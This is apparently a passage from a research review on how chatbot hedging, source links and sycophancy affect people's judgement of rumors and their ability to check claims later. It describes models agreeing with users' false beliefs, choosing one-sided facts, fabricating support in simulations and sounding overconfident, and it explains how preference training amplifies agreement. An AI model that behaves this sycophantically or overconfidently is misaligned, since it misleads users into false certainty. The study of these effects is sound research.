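The diagram reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened links for 32% of the questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram made people feel able to judge the answer without leaving the page. One participant said there was no need to check because the tool had summarized the key information. A display meant to make people careful can therefore lead them to skip the checks that would have shown whether the answer was right.

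The uncertainty scores in this experiment came from an older model, and such scores often understate uncertainty. Better scores might have improved people's accuracy, but people who stop checking would depend on those scores even more.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that telling people about the risks of using AI for health information lowered every kind of trust it measured, including belief in the AI's competence and willingness to follow its advice. But a general warning like this applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it can help people tell them apart only if it leads them to check the answers.

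### Do links and contradictions help?

Sources give readers something to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested them with 308 Americans. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. Some of its answers included an explanation, three links, or both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the chatbot:

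| What the chatbot gave | Agreement when it was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and links | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Even with links, people were right only about 53% of the time overall, compared with 45% when they saw just the answer. The questions were unusually hard because the researchers had chosen ones that most people got wrong in a pilot study.

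People opened a link only about a quarter of the times they could. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. Links would be less useful for a new rumor if every page had copied it from the same source.

A visible contradiction can also alert readers to a wrong answer. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. The researchers did not add these contradictions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the effect. A plausible but false story about a bakery may not contain a contradiction.

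### Can models hedge truthfully?

Hedges are useful only if they reflect real differences in how likely a model is to be wrong. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested part of this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, then asked each question again several times and checked how often the new answers contradicted the original. If three out of ten did, they put the model's confidence in the original answer at 70%.

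The researchers could then calculate the average confidence behind each phrase, such as "it is likely". A model doesn't have to use these phrases as people do, but it must use them consistently for readers to learn what they mean.

Each model used a given phrase fairly consistently within one set of questions. Its average confidence when using the phrase predicted its confidence on similar questions with an average error of 8 to 16 percentage points. On different kinds of questions, the error was 12 to 29 points. For GPT-5, it rose from 11 points to 26. A phrase that means about 80% confidence on one subject could therefore mean about 55% on another.

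Most models ranked phrases in a similar order across subjects, but this was partly because the rankings included statements with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Small differences between a chatbot's hedges are therefore hard to interpret. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the latest chatbots may be more consistent.

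A chatbot can also be consistent but wrong. If it finds the same false rumor on every page it retrieves, it may repeat the rumor every time someone asks, and it would appear very confident by this method.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, compared the confidence of models' wording with their accuracy in five languages. When GPT-4o used its most confident wording, it was wrong about 15% of the time, and two Llama 3.1 models were wrong 39% and 49% of the time. The researchers asked the models to express their certainty because earlier work had found that models rarely do so unprompted. One explanation is that people prefer confident answers, and companies use people's preferences to train their models. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), such training, biases in the data and the context of the conversation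 all influence how a model expresses uncertainty.

Models can often give a more realistic estimate when someone asks for one. In the puzzle experiments, GPT-4.1 placed the right piece 53% of the time across all recorded games, while its internal probabilities implied 97% confidence. When Poelitz and colleagues separately asked it how likely each piece was to be correct, it gave the piece it had placed an average of 55%. But models seldom raised such doubts unprompted. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 after 6.2% and GPT-5 after 16.7%.

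The models also expressed some kinds of uncertainty more than others. When the instructions became vaguer, they made more errors and their stated uncertainty rose. When the researchers added look-alike pieces, errors also rose sharply, but stated uncertainty hardly changed. A model often chose a look-alike and expressed almost as much confidence in it as it had in the right piece. If something similar happens with rumors, chatbots may hedge when a question is vague but not when a false claim closely resembles a true one.

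### The same hedge in another language

Rathi and colleagues also tested how people interpret confident and hedged wording in different languages. They recruited bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese, about 45 per language pair. Each person saw 60 hard trivia questions, half in each language, with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". For each question, they chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves.

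When the AI sounded certain, people relied on it 55% of the time in French, 62% in German, 66% in English and 79% in Japanese. They were also more likely to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. One explanation is that Japanese speakers use phrases like "I think" and "maybe" more often in ordinary speech, so these phrases are a weaker sign of doubt.

Models hedge more in Japanese too, but this doesn't necessarily protect Japanese readers, because they are more likely to ignore the hedges. A company that translates its chatbot's hedges word for word may therefore find that they don't make readers more cautious.

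The participants never saw the AI's full answers, and every question had an answer they could look up. The experiment shows how people react to a phrase, but not whether the phrase helps them judge a claim.

### "I don't know" and "nobody knows yet"

When a chatbot says "I don't know," somebody else may still have the answer, so it makes sense to search or ask elsewhere. "Nobody knows yet" is a claim about the state of the evidence, and if it is true, another search will only turn up more guesses and the best response is to wait.

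Many rumors have no published confirmation, but someone knows whether they are true. If a rumor says a bakery is closing, the baker knows whether it is, so a chatbot would be wrong to say that nobody knows. It would be more accurate for the chatbot to say that it found no published confirmation and that the baker could settle the question.

Kim and colleagues asked participants in their medical experiment why they thought the AI had hedged. Among people who saw "It's not clear", 51.5% blamed conflicting or unreliable information or the difficulty of the question, compared with 41.3% of people who saw "I'm not sure". Only 7.4% of the first group blamed the AI's limits, compared with 20.7% of the second. Impersonal wording therefore directs some attention to the evidence, but many people interpreted both phrases in the same way.

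In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, some of the low-confidence answers also gave the state of the evidence as the reason for the uncertainty. One said that the sources the chatbot had checked did not all agree about the dose of a drug. Compared with labels or percentages that gave no reason, these explanations did not clearly change how accurate people thought the answers were.

However, both experiments used questions with known answers, so any statement that the evidence was unclear was misleading. In the conversations about recent shootings, the AI did stress how much was still unknown, but it also argued against people's theories. That experiment therefore can't separate the effect of admitting that a question is open from the effect of those arguments.

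None of these experiments tested "nobody knows yet" on its own as an answer to an unresolved question. Results for other "unsure" answers are not a reliable guide to its effect. In earlier experiments, those answers sometimes raised belief in false headlines and sometimes lowered trust in true ones.

Researchers could test this directly by collecting unresolved rumors and randomly assigning people to read "I don't know", "nobody has confirmed this yet" or no answer. Participants would estimate the probability that each rumor is true, and the researchers would score those estimates once the facts came out. Since some of the rumors would prove true, the researchers could see whether people take "nobody has confirmed this yet" as a reason to wait or as a polite way of saying that the rumor is false.

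## What happens when a chatbot agrees with what the user already suspects?

People often ask chatbots about rumors they already half believe. One neighbor may type "The landlord forced the bakery out, didn't he?" while another asks "Isn't the landlord story just gossip?" If the chatbot is sycophantic and agrees with both, each may think an outside source supports their view.

### Why training can reward agreement

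Companies train chatbots partly on people's preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they like better. A separate program, called a reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers raters tend to pick. The company then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score higher.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how this process can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit. In a simple case, every answer either agrees or disagrees with the user's false belief, and all answers of the same kind get the same score $r$. Training then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

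$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{after}}(\text{disagree})}=\frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{disagree})}\times e^{\beta\,(r_{\text{agree}}-r_{\text{disagree}})}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user 60% of the time. A standard reward model turns these 3 to 2 odds into a score difference of about 0.41, so each unit of $\beta$ multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. If $\beta$ is 5, a chatbot that used to agree with false beliefs 20% of the time will agree about 65% of the time, which is more often than the raters preferred agreement.

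Training that makes a chatbot agree with users more often has less effect if the chatbot had a firm answer to begin with. The same training that raises agreement from 50% to 88% raises it only from 1% to 7%. When nobody has confirmed or refuted a rumor, the chatbot has no firm answer, so a preference for agreement can change its response a lot.

Sycophancy isn't inevitable, because training a chatbot on raters' preferences makes it agree less if raters reliably prefer corrections. In their experiments, however, Shapira and colleagues often found that agreement scored higher, and optimizing for those scores changed behavior in every setup they tried.

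### How often do current models go along with the user?

Current models differ widely in how much their answers shift with the user's view. Botas and colleagues tested 18 models on 349 propositions, using about 11,000 prompts that ranged from skeptical to credulous. They measured how far the belief expressed in an answer moves when the user's apparent belief moves, using the logarithm of the odds for both. A score of 0 means the answer doesn't depend on the user's view, and 100 means it moves as far as the user's view does.

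Among the flagship models of August 2026, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. At a score of 28, a model that would otherwise give a claim a 50% chance would express about 40% belief to a user who seems 20% sure and about 60% to a user who seems 80% sure.

Scores were much higher when users assigned a task instead of asking a question. For example, a neighbor might ask for help writing a post about how the landlord drove the bakery out. Flagship models scored between 17 and 70 on such prompts, and Claude Fable 5 scored 19. At a score of 70, the same two users would get answers expressing about 27% and 73% belief. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks in which the truth clearly mattered, so the models should have questioned the assumption.

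The scores depend on how the prompts are worded. Two language models wrote the prompts, and every tested model scored 8 to 22 points higher on the conversational prompts written by one than on those written by the other. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed, so the ranking is more reliable than any single score.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, measured how a user's belief affects accuracy. They took 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese web searches and asked three models to answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain" from memory. In some versions the user added a belief, such as "I think the answer is Yes." The table shows how often each model was right when it reasoned before answering:

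| Model | No belief stated | User's belief is right | User's belief is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 61% | 71% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 64% | 55% |
| Doubao | 63% | 73% | 63% |

Overall accuracy rose when the user stated a correct belief and fell by a limited amount when the belief was wrong. But in both cases, all three models in the table answered "Uncertain" less often. Doubao's share of uncertain answers fell from 16% to 5% when the user was right and to 6% when the user was wrong. On questions Qwen had answered "Uncertain" when the user stated no belief, it gave the user's wrong answer 56% of the time once the user stated it.

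Those initially uncertain answers are the closest match for an unresolved rumor, about which the model has little information. A user who mentions a suspicion may get a confident answer where the chatbot would otherwise have expressed uncertainty.

Liu and colleagues also told the models not to agree with the user unless the facts supported it. This raised Qwen's accuracy from 56% to 63% when the user was wrong. But when Doubao answered without reasoning first, the instruction lowered its accuracy from 42% to 38% and raised its uncertain answers from 36% to 50%. That is a worse result on questions with known answers, but more uncertainty might be an improvement on an unresolved rumor.

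Models usually resist a wrong suggestion better when they are confident in their own answer, but *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4 switched answers even after stating 98.9% confidence.

### Is some of this reasonable?

A neighbor's suspicion about the bakery can be evidence even if she gives no reason for it, because she may have noticed something that isn't on any website. Botas and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by removing prompts that contained new evidence and choosing topics on which users were unlikely to have more information than the model.

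*BASIL* (2025) compared models' stated probabilities with those given by Bayes' rule. The user's belief shifted the models' probabilities more strongly than a third party's belief did, which is hard to justify if neither person gives a reason. But some models generally respond too weakly to evidence, and sycophancy could accidentally bring their final probabilities closer to the correct ones.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models treat the user's belief as one more piece of information and often give it too much weight. They added wrong suggestions to multiple-choice questions that four recent models could answer correctly. The models followed a suggestion more often when it came from the user than from an unnamed person, and more often still when it came from an expert or a textbook. It made little difference whether the models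 expected that the user or only a private grader would see the answer, which is hard to explain if they were simply trying to please the user.

Companies that reduce sycophancy may also make their models less responsive to credible sources. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and a credible source's answer 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did so 21% and 27% of the time. Opus was much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most of the credible sources, and the suggested answer was right in half of the questions. Instructions against sycophancy made models less responsive to both users and sources. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad disabled 1,000 of the internal weights behind sycophancy in two small models, both also became less likely to accept good corrections.

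This is consistent with the explanation based on training, because a model could learn from raters' preferences to give users' claims too much weight and then do so regardless of who is watching.

A chatbot can mislead a user even when it responds reasonably to her suspicion. Suppose it gives a story about a landlord a 50% chance of being true, then raises this to 60% because the user lives nearby and believes the story. The new estimate may be sensible, but the only added evidence is her own opinion. If she treats the higher figure as independent support, she counts her suspicion twice. The chatbot could prevent this by telling her what it found apart from what she said.

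### How people can grow surer without learning anything

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that this kind of double counting can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Their argument starts with a user who has seen evidence $d_0$ and gives each possible explanation $h$ a probability $p(h\mid d_0)$. The user mentions one explanation, $h^*$, to a chatbot, and is more likely to mention an explanation they find more probable.

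An impartial chatbot would reply with an example of what actually happens in the world. A sycophantic one replies with an example $d_1$ of what we would expect to see if $h^*$ were true. The user doesn't know this, treats the example as independent evidence, and updates by Bayes' rule. Averaged over all the explanations users might mention and all the examples they might get, the new belief in any explanation $h$ is

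$$\sum_{d_1}\left[\sum_{h^*}p(d_1\mid h^*)\,p(h^*\mid d_0)\right]\frac{p(d_1\mid h)\,p(h\mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'}p(d_1\mid h')\,p(h'\mid d_0)}=p(h\mid d_0)$$

The part in square brackets is how often users see a particular example, and the denominator is how often they expected to see it. The chatbot built its examples from the users' own beliefs, so the two are equal and cancel. The remaining terms add up to the belief users started with. The truth is not in the equation, so it can't affect the result.

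For example, suppose 100 neighbors each think there is a 60% chance that the landlord caused the closure and a 40% chance that the baker is retiring. Sixty mention the landlord to the chatbot and 40 mention retirement. The chatbot gives each neighbor one fact. In each group, 60% get a fact that supports the explanation they mentioned, and 40% get one that supports the other. The 52 people who hear a fact that supports the landlord explanation (36 from the first group and 16 from the second) raise their belief in it to 69%. The other 48 lower theirs to 50%, so the average is still 60%.

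An impartial chatbot would do better. If the landlord really was responsible, 60 people would hear a fact pointing to him, and the average would rise to about 61.5%. If he wasn't, only 40 people would hear such a fact, and the average would fall to about 57.7%. After many such answers, nearly everyone would know what happened.

Individual neighbors still become more certain with the sycophantic chatbot. Someone who keeps asking about the landlord mostly hears facts that fit that theory. After enough conversations, about 60 of the neighbors will be almost certain that it was the landlord and about 40 that it was retirement. The average belief across all the neighbors hasn't changed, but one of the two groups is now almost certain of the wrong explanation.

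The exact result requires people to mention explanations in proportion to how probable they find them. If all 100 neighbors asked about the likelier explanation instead, the average would rise to 61.5% after one answer and keep rising. Belief would drift toward the popular suspicion whether or not the landlord was responsible.

### Finding the rule behind 2-4-6

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. Many people guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and used a positive test strategy, which means they proposed sets they expected to fit, such as 8-10-12. These sets fit, but only because the actual rule was "increasing numbers".

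In the new version, the rule was "all three numbers must be even", and a chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied the examples. The 557 participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then got a new set of numbers and answered again, for three rounds in total.

The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups. To someone who guessed "increases by two", a confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14. Another chatbot used random even numbers, and the default one got no instructions about which examples to choose:

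| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behavior | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default chatbot became slightly more confident, although about 94% of them were wrong. In a fifth group, where the chatbot enthusiastically praised people's thinking, 11.8% found the rule. The praise therefore didn't seem to do extra harm, and the choice of examples may matter more than praise.

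Some of the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers had predicted that people given confirming examples would find the rule less often than people given disconfirming ones, but the difference (8.4% versus 14.1%) was not statistically significant. The default chatbot did significantly worse than the disconfirming one only on a test that looked for a difference in one direction. The largest gap, between the default chatbot and random examples, was highly significant, but the researchers had not listed it among their main predictions.

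They also concluded that the default and confirming chatbots were equivalent. But their test treated discovery rates as equivalent if they differed by up to 11.9 percentage points, which is twice the default group's rate.

More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. People who found the random examples baffling may have given up, which would make that group's success rate look too high. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if 16% of the random group had quit and none of them would have found the rule, the rate would still have been about 25%.

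Every example in the game was true, so the default chatbot misled people only by which examples it chose. A chatbot could mislead someone in a similar way if it answered a question about the landlord by listing other shops that closed after rent increases. But a number puzzle is low-stakes, and the chatbot's job was to give examples. In an ordinary conversation, it could also mention other explanations.

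### Twelve confirmations in a row

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated much longer conversations to try to explain cases in which people become certain of outlandish beliefs after talking to a chatbot for days or weeks. One project has documented almost 300 such cases.

The simulated user starts out 50% sure of a claim. In each round, she states an opinion, and she is more likely to state the one she currently finds more probable. The chatbot has two relevant facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one gives whatever response best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to make something up. She assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates her belief by Bayes'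 rule.

A fact that supports her suspicion is 1.5 times as likely if the suspicion is true (60% against 40%), so each confirmation multiplies her odds by 1.5. After $n$ confirmations in a row, her belief is

$$P=\frac{1.5^{\,n}}{1+1.5^{\,n}}$$

After four confirmations she is about 84% sure, after eight 96%, and after twelve 99.2%. Someone who started 70% sure needs only ten to pass 99%. None of these facts is strong evidence, and her response to each one is reasonable if the chatbot is impartial.

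Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often users became at least 99% sure of something false. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. When every response was sycophantic, it happened in half of the conversations, because users became certain of whichever opinion they had stated first. Even when only one response in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

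Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because a chatbot with several facts can pick the ones that support the user's suspicion. If the suspicion is false, a single random fact supports it 40% of the time. With two facts, the chance that at least one supports it is 64% ($1-0.6^2$), and with five it is 92%.

These differences add up quickly. For a user who keeps stating the same false suspicion, the chance of twelve confirmations in a row is:

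| How the chatbot chooses its response | Chance of twelve confirmations |
|---|---|
| Reports a random true fact | About 1 in 60,000 |
| Picks the better of two true facts | About 1 in 200 |
| Picks the best of five true facts | More than 1 in 3 |
| Can make facts up | Certain |

A web search usually gives a chatbot more than two facts to choose from, so a chatbot that cites only accurate pages could still mislead someone badly. Chandra and colleagues simulated only the case with two facts.

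Warning the user also helped. Suppose a user knows that the chatbot always picks the more supportive of two true facts. She would get a confirmation 84% of the time if her suspicion were true and 64% of the time if it were false, so each confirmation should multiply her odds by only about 1.3. She should take a contradiction very seriously, because it means that neither fact supported her suspicion. But the simulated users who were warned didn't know how sycophantic their chatbot was and had to work it out from its answers. They noticed and stopped trusting it when it was very sycophantic, but some still became certain of something false when it was sycophantic half the time or less.

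Combining the two measures kept the rate low, but it still rose above the impartial baseline when at least a fifth of the responses were sycophantic. A chatbot limited to true facts misled warned users more than one that could make facts up. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because selective use of true facts is harder to detect.

The simulation leaves out much of real life. The user never searches elsewhere, asks a friend or loses interest, every fact is equally strong, and there are only two possible answers. A person who asks one question about a bakery is in much less danger than someone who spends 100 rounds on the same suspicion.

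The researchers also cite an estimate that models respond sycophantically 50% to 70% of the time. This estimate comes from a 2025 study of older models, which changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases, according to Batista and Griffiths. Botas and colleagues found that some newer models seem to be much less sycophantic in conversation.

### Does agreement make people surer?

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four language models and four political topics. Brief conversations with chatbots that researchers had told to agree with users made people more certain of their views, while chatbots that challenged those views made people less certain.

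Ordinary chatbots can also raise confidence, but not necessarily by agreeing. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30 that included predicting the stock market, estimating a tax bill and dividing money with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or a version instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning.

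The ordinary chatbot made people more certain of their decisions, by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 on tasks without one. Some of that increase was probably justified, because people's answers also became more accurate. The more sycophantic version raised certainty further.

Naveed and Fain (2026) found a smaller effect in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one put accuracy and independent judgment first, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the versions.

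People lost confidence more often with the independent version, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6% for the default. The overall difference across versions fell just short of significance after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed moderate effects.

Naveed and Fain also describe a study of personal conflicts that Cheng and colleagues published in Science in 2026. Sycophantic AI made people surer they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. This effect is serious, but deciding whether you owe a friend an apology is different from judging whether a rumor is true. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the study compared sycophantic AI with AI that pushed back, so it doesn't show the effect of using AI instead of deciding alone.

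### Does it make opinions more extreme?

Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots also made political attitudes more extreme. They found that one-sided facts caused this effect, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. In the number puzzle, too, the choice of examples seemed to matter more than praise. A chatbot with a neutral tone could therefore push people toward an extreme view if it mentioned only the facts that supported their side.

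But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models in the same research had no effect on attitudes. The shifts came from chatbots the researchers had told to agree or disagree. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference among all four versions in how often people changed their opinions, which happened in 36% to 39% of discussions.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot made people's choices less extreme, even though it was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chatbot and about 0.81 apart after talking to the ordinary one. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though often not by a statistically significant amount.

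This surprised experts. Before seeing the results, 82% of 249 researchers had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

The other 38% of the considerations probably mattered more. People usually know the reasons for their own view, so hearing them again should change little. A reason on the other side is more likely to be new. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, 77% of its considerations supported the user, and the moderating effect almost disappeared. Even this version did not make choices significantly more extreme than having no chatbot.

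The chatbots in the experiment were fairly typical. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, and all of them supported the user's leaning more than they opposed it. About two-thirds were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot.

This suggests that a somewhat agreeable chatbot can still be useful for judging a rumor if it brings up an explanation the user hadn't considered. The neighbor who blames the landlord may not have thought about retirement or falling sales. However, the experiment was about decisions, for which the chatbot could always find arguments on both sides. When everything published about a rumor supports it, the chatbot may have no opposing facts to offer.

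### Does it make people less accurate?

The experiments had different results. On tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with using no chatbot. The more sycophantic version reduced errors less, although the difference between the two versions was not always significant. It also raised certainty more, so extra sycophancy seems to widen the gap between people's certainty and their accuracy.

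In the number puzzle, people did much worse with the default chatbot than with random examples. But no group worked without a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether using one made people less accurate than they would have been alone. The political and policy discussions don't show this either, because they were about opinions with no agreed correct answer.

Agreement can make beliefs less accurate without affecting discernment. In the earlier example, a reader gives ten plausible claims a 70% chance each, and six of them are true. If a chatbot agrees with all ten and the reader raises each estimate to 85%, discernment stays at zero, but the Brier score worsens from 0.25 to about 0.30. A study that measured only discernment would miss this loss of accuracy.

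None of these experiments recorded people's suspicions about an unresolved rumor and later checked which ones were right. The evidence that a chatbot designed to agree can make people more certain is therefore much stronger than the evidence that ordinary chatbot agreement leads them to misjudge rumors.

### Do people want a chatbot that agrees with them?

Users seem to dislike being contradicted, but they don't necessarily want more flattery than ordinary chatbots already provide. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to ones that challenged them. They also saw the sycophantic ones as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. If people judge bias this way, they are unlikely to notice when a chatbot gives them a one-sided answer.

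In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, by at most 0.07 points on a five-point scale. In Naveed and Fain's study, people also rated the default version about as highly as the two sycophantic ones.

The independent version was the least popular in that study, scoring 3.73 out of 5 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the default. But it was the most reliable in a separate test, in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer to factual questions. It ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default and 9% for the most sycophantic version.

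People may have disliked the independent version's tone more than its disagreement, because the instructions changed both. A company might be able to make a chatbot that disagrees more pleasantly. But a company that chose among the four versions using only these ratings would have rejected the one that was best at keeping its correct answers.

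## Do people judge new claims better after the chatbot is gone?

A chatbot can correct one belief without teaching anything that helps with the next claim. Suppose a neighbor stops believing a rumor about a bakery because a chatbot finds a public record showing that the landlord renewed the lease at the old rent. A week later she hears that the pharmacy is closing, and she has no chatbot to ask. The fact about the bakery's lease won't help her judge this claim, but if she learned to ask who would know and whether there is a record, she can ask those questions again.

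The conversations that weakened belief in a conspiracy theory for at least two months show that a correction can last, but not that people learned a method for judging claims. To find that out, researchers have to test people on new claims without the chatbot, preferably after a delay.

### A month of practice

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people in the United States and Britain through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or AI-generated. They then discussed the items with GPT-4o, which could search the web, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items on their own.

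Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average when people discussed an item with the chatbot. But on new items that people judged alone afterward, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items.

This decline may reflect tiredness or being used to having help, rather than a loss of skill, because people judged those new items right after using the chatbot. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone used the chatbot, is a better measure of lasting skill. It was 6.8 points lower in week four than in the first session, but the uncertainty interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. People showed no sign of learning from the month of practice, but they didn't clearly get worse.

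The study also had no comparison group that did the same task without a chatbot, so boredom or harder items in later sessions could have lowered accuracy too. Rani and colleagues acknowledge the missing group, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes the same criticism. The sample was also small. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, and each person judged only about four new items alone per session.

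Before the study began, the researchers removed 6 of their 55 news items because the chatbot system had misclassified them. This made the chatbot's task easier, which probably inflated the 21-point gain but wouldn't explain the later decline.

Experiments in other subjects make a short-term decline more believable. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), some people solved five reading problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, while a control group saw general test-taking tips. Everyone then solved three more problems without AI. People who had used the AI did worse, and similar experiments with fractions had the same result. These tests came immediately after the AI was removed, so they don't show whether the effect lasts.

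People were poor judges of what they had learned. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants as starting out skeptical and gradually gaining confidence in the AI. One of them said it had taught them the habit of checking a story against several credible sources, yet the group as a whole showed no improvement. Another participant noticed the problem, saying the chatbot had checked the sources while "I was fairly passive in this process".

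### One week after a conversation

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, preregistered experiment in the United States, India and Singapore that did include a control group. The experiment used real photographs with false captions. One caption, on a picture of a 2020 parade in Ohio, claimed that more than 200,000 Amish people had registered to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024. Such a claim can sound plausible, and the photograph has no signs of fakery that would expose it.

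The researchers randomly assigned people to see unrelated news, links to sources or a written explanation, or to talk with a chatbot. The chatbot asked questions about the picture, the evidence and the source before giving its verdict. More than 4,000 people took part, but the paper's sample figure of about 2,200 covers only the chatbot and control groups.

Right after the conversations, discernment was 0.097 standard deviations higher in the chatbot group than in the control group, a small gain of about 0.06 points on a five-point scale. Links and written explanations had no significant effect on discernment, but all three formats made people slightly less willing to share false claims.

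"Discernment" here means average accuracy across items. The paper describes all six items as misinformation, even though its scoring rules allow for true ones. If most or all of the items were false, people could have raised their scores just by becoming more suspicious.

A week later, the chatbot group's advantage had disappeared. Jaidka and colleagues argue that this was more than ordinary forgetting, because the chatbot group declined relative to the control group while the other two groups hardly changed. But the control group had received no correction to forget. If $C$ and $N$ are the average scores of the chatbot and control groups, and 1 and 2 are the two occasions, the researchers' measure of change is

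$$(C_2-C_1)-(N_2-N_1)=(C_2-N_2)-(C_1-N_1)$$

The right side is the later advantage minus the initial one. If people forget everything they gained, the later advantage is zero and the measure equals the initial advantage with a minus sign. A format that helped more at first will therefore show a larger decline, even if people forget all the formats equally:

| Format | Initial advantage over control (points) | Change over the week relative to control (points) |
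|---|---|---|
| Links | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Written explanation | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| Chatbot | +0.06 | −0.10 |

Complete forgetting would produce a change of about −0.06 for the chatbot. The observed change was −0.10, with an uncertainty interval of about −0.22 to +0.02, so ordinary forgetting can explain it. This comparison is approximate because not everyone returned for the second test, but the pooled results don't show that the chatbot left people worse off than no correction.

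### Did any country show more than forgetting?

The immediate gain was similar in the three countries, at 0.095 standard deviations in the United States, 0.086 in India and 0.116 in Singapore, but none of these gains was significant on its own. Over the following week, the chatbot group fell relative to the control group by 0.01 points in the United States, 0.16 in India and 0.15 in Singapore. None of these changes was significant either, and a test found no reliable difference between countries.

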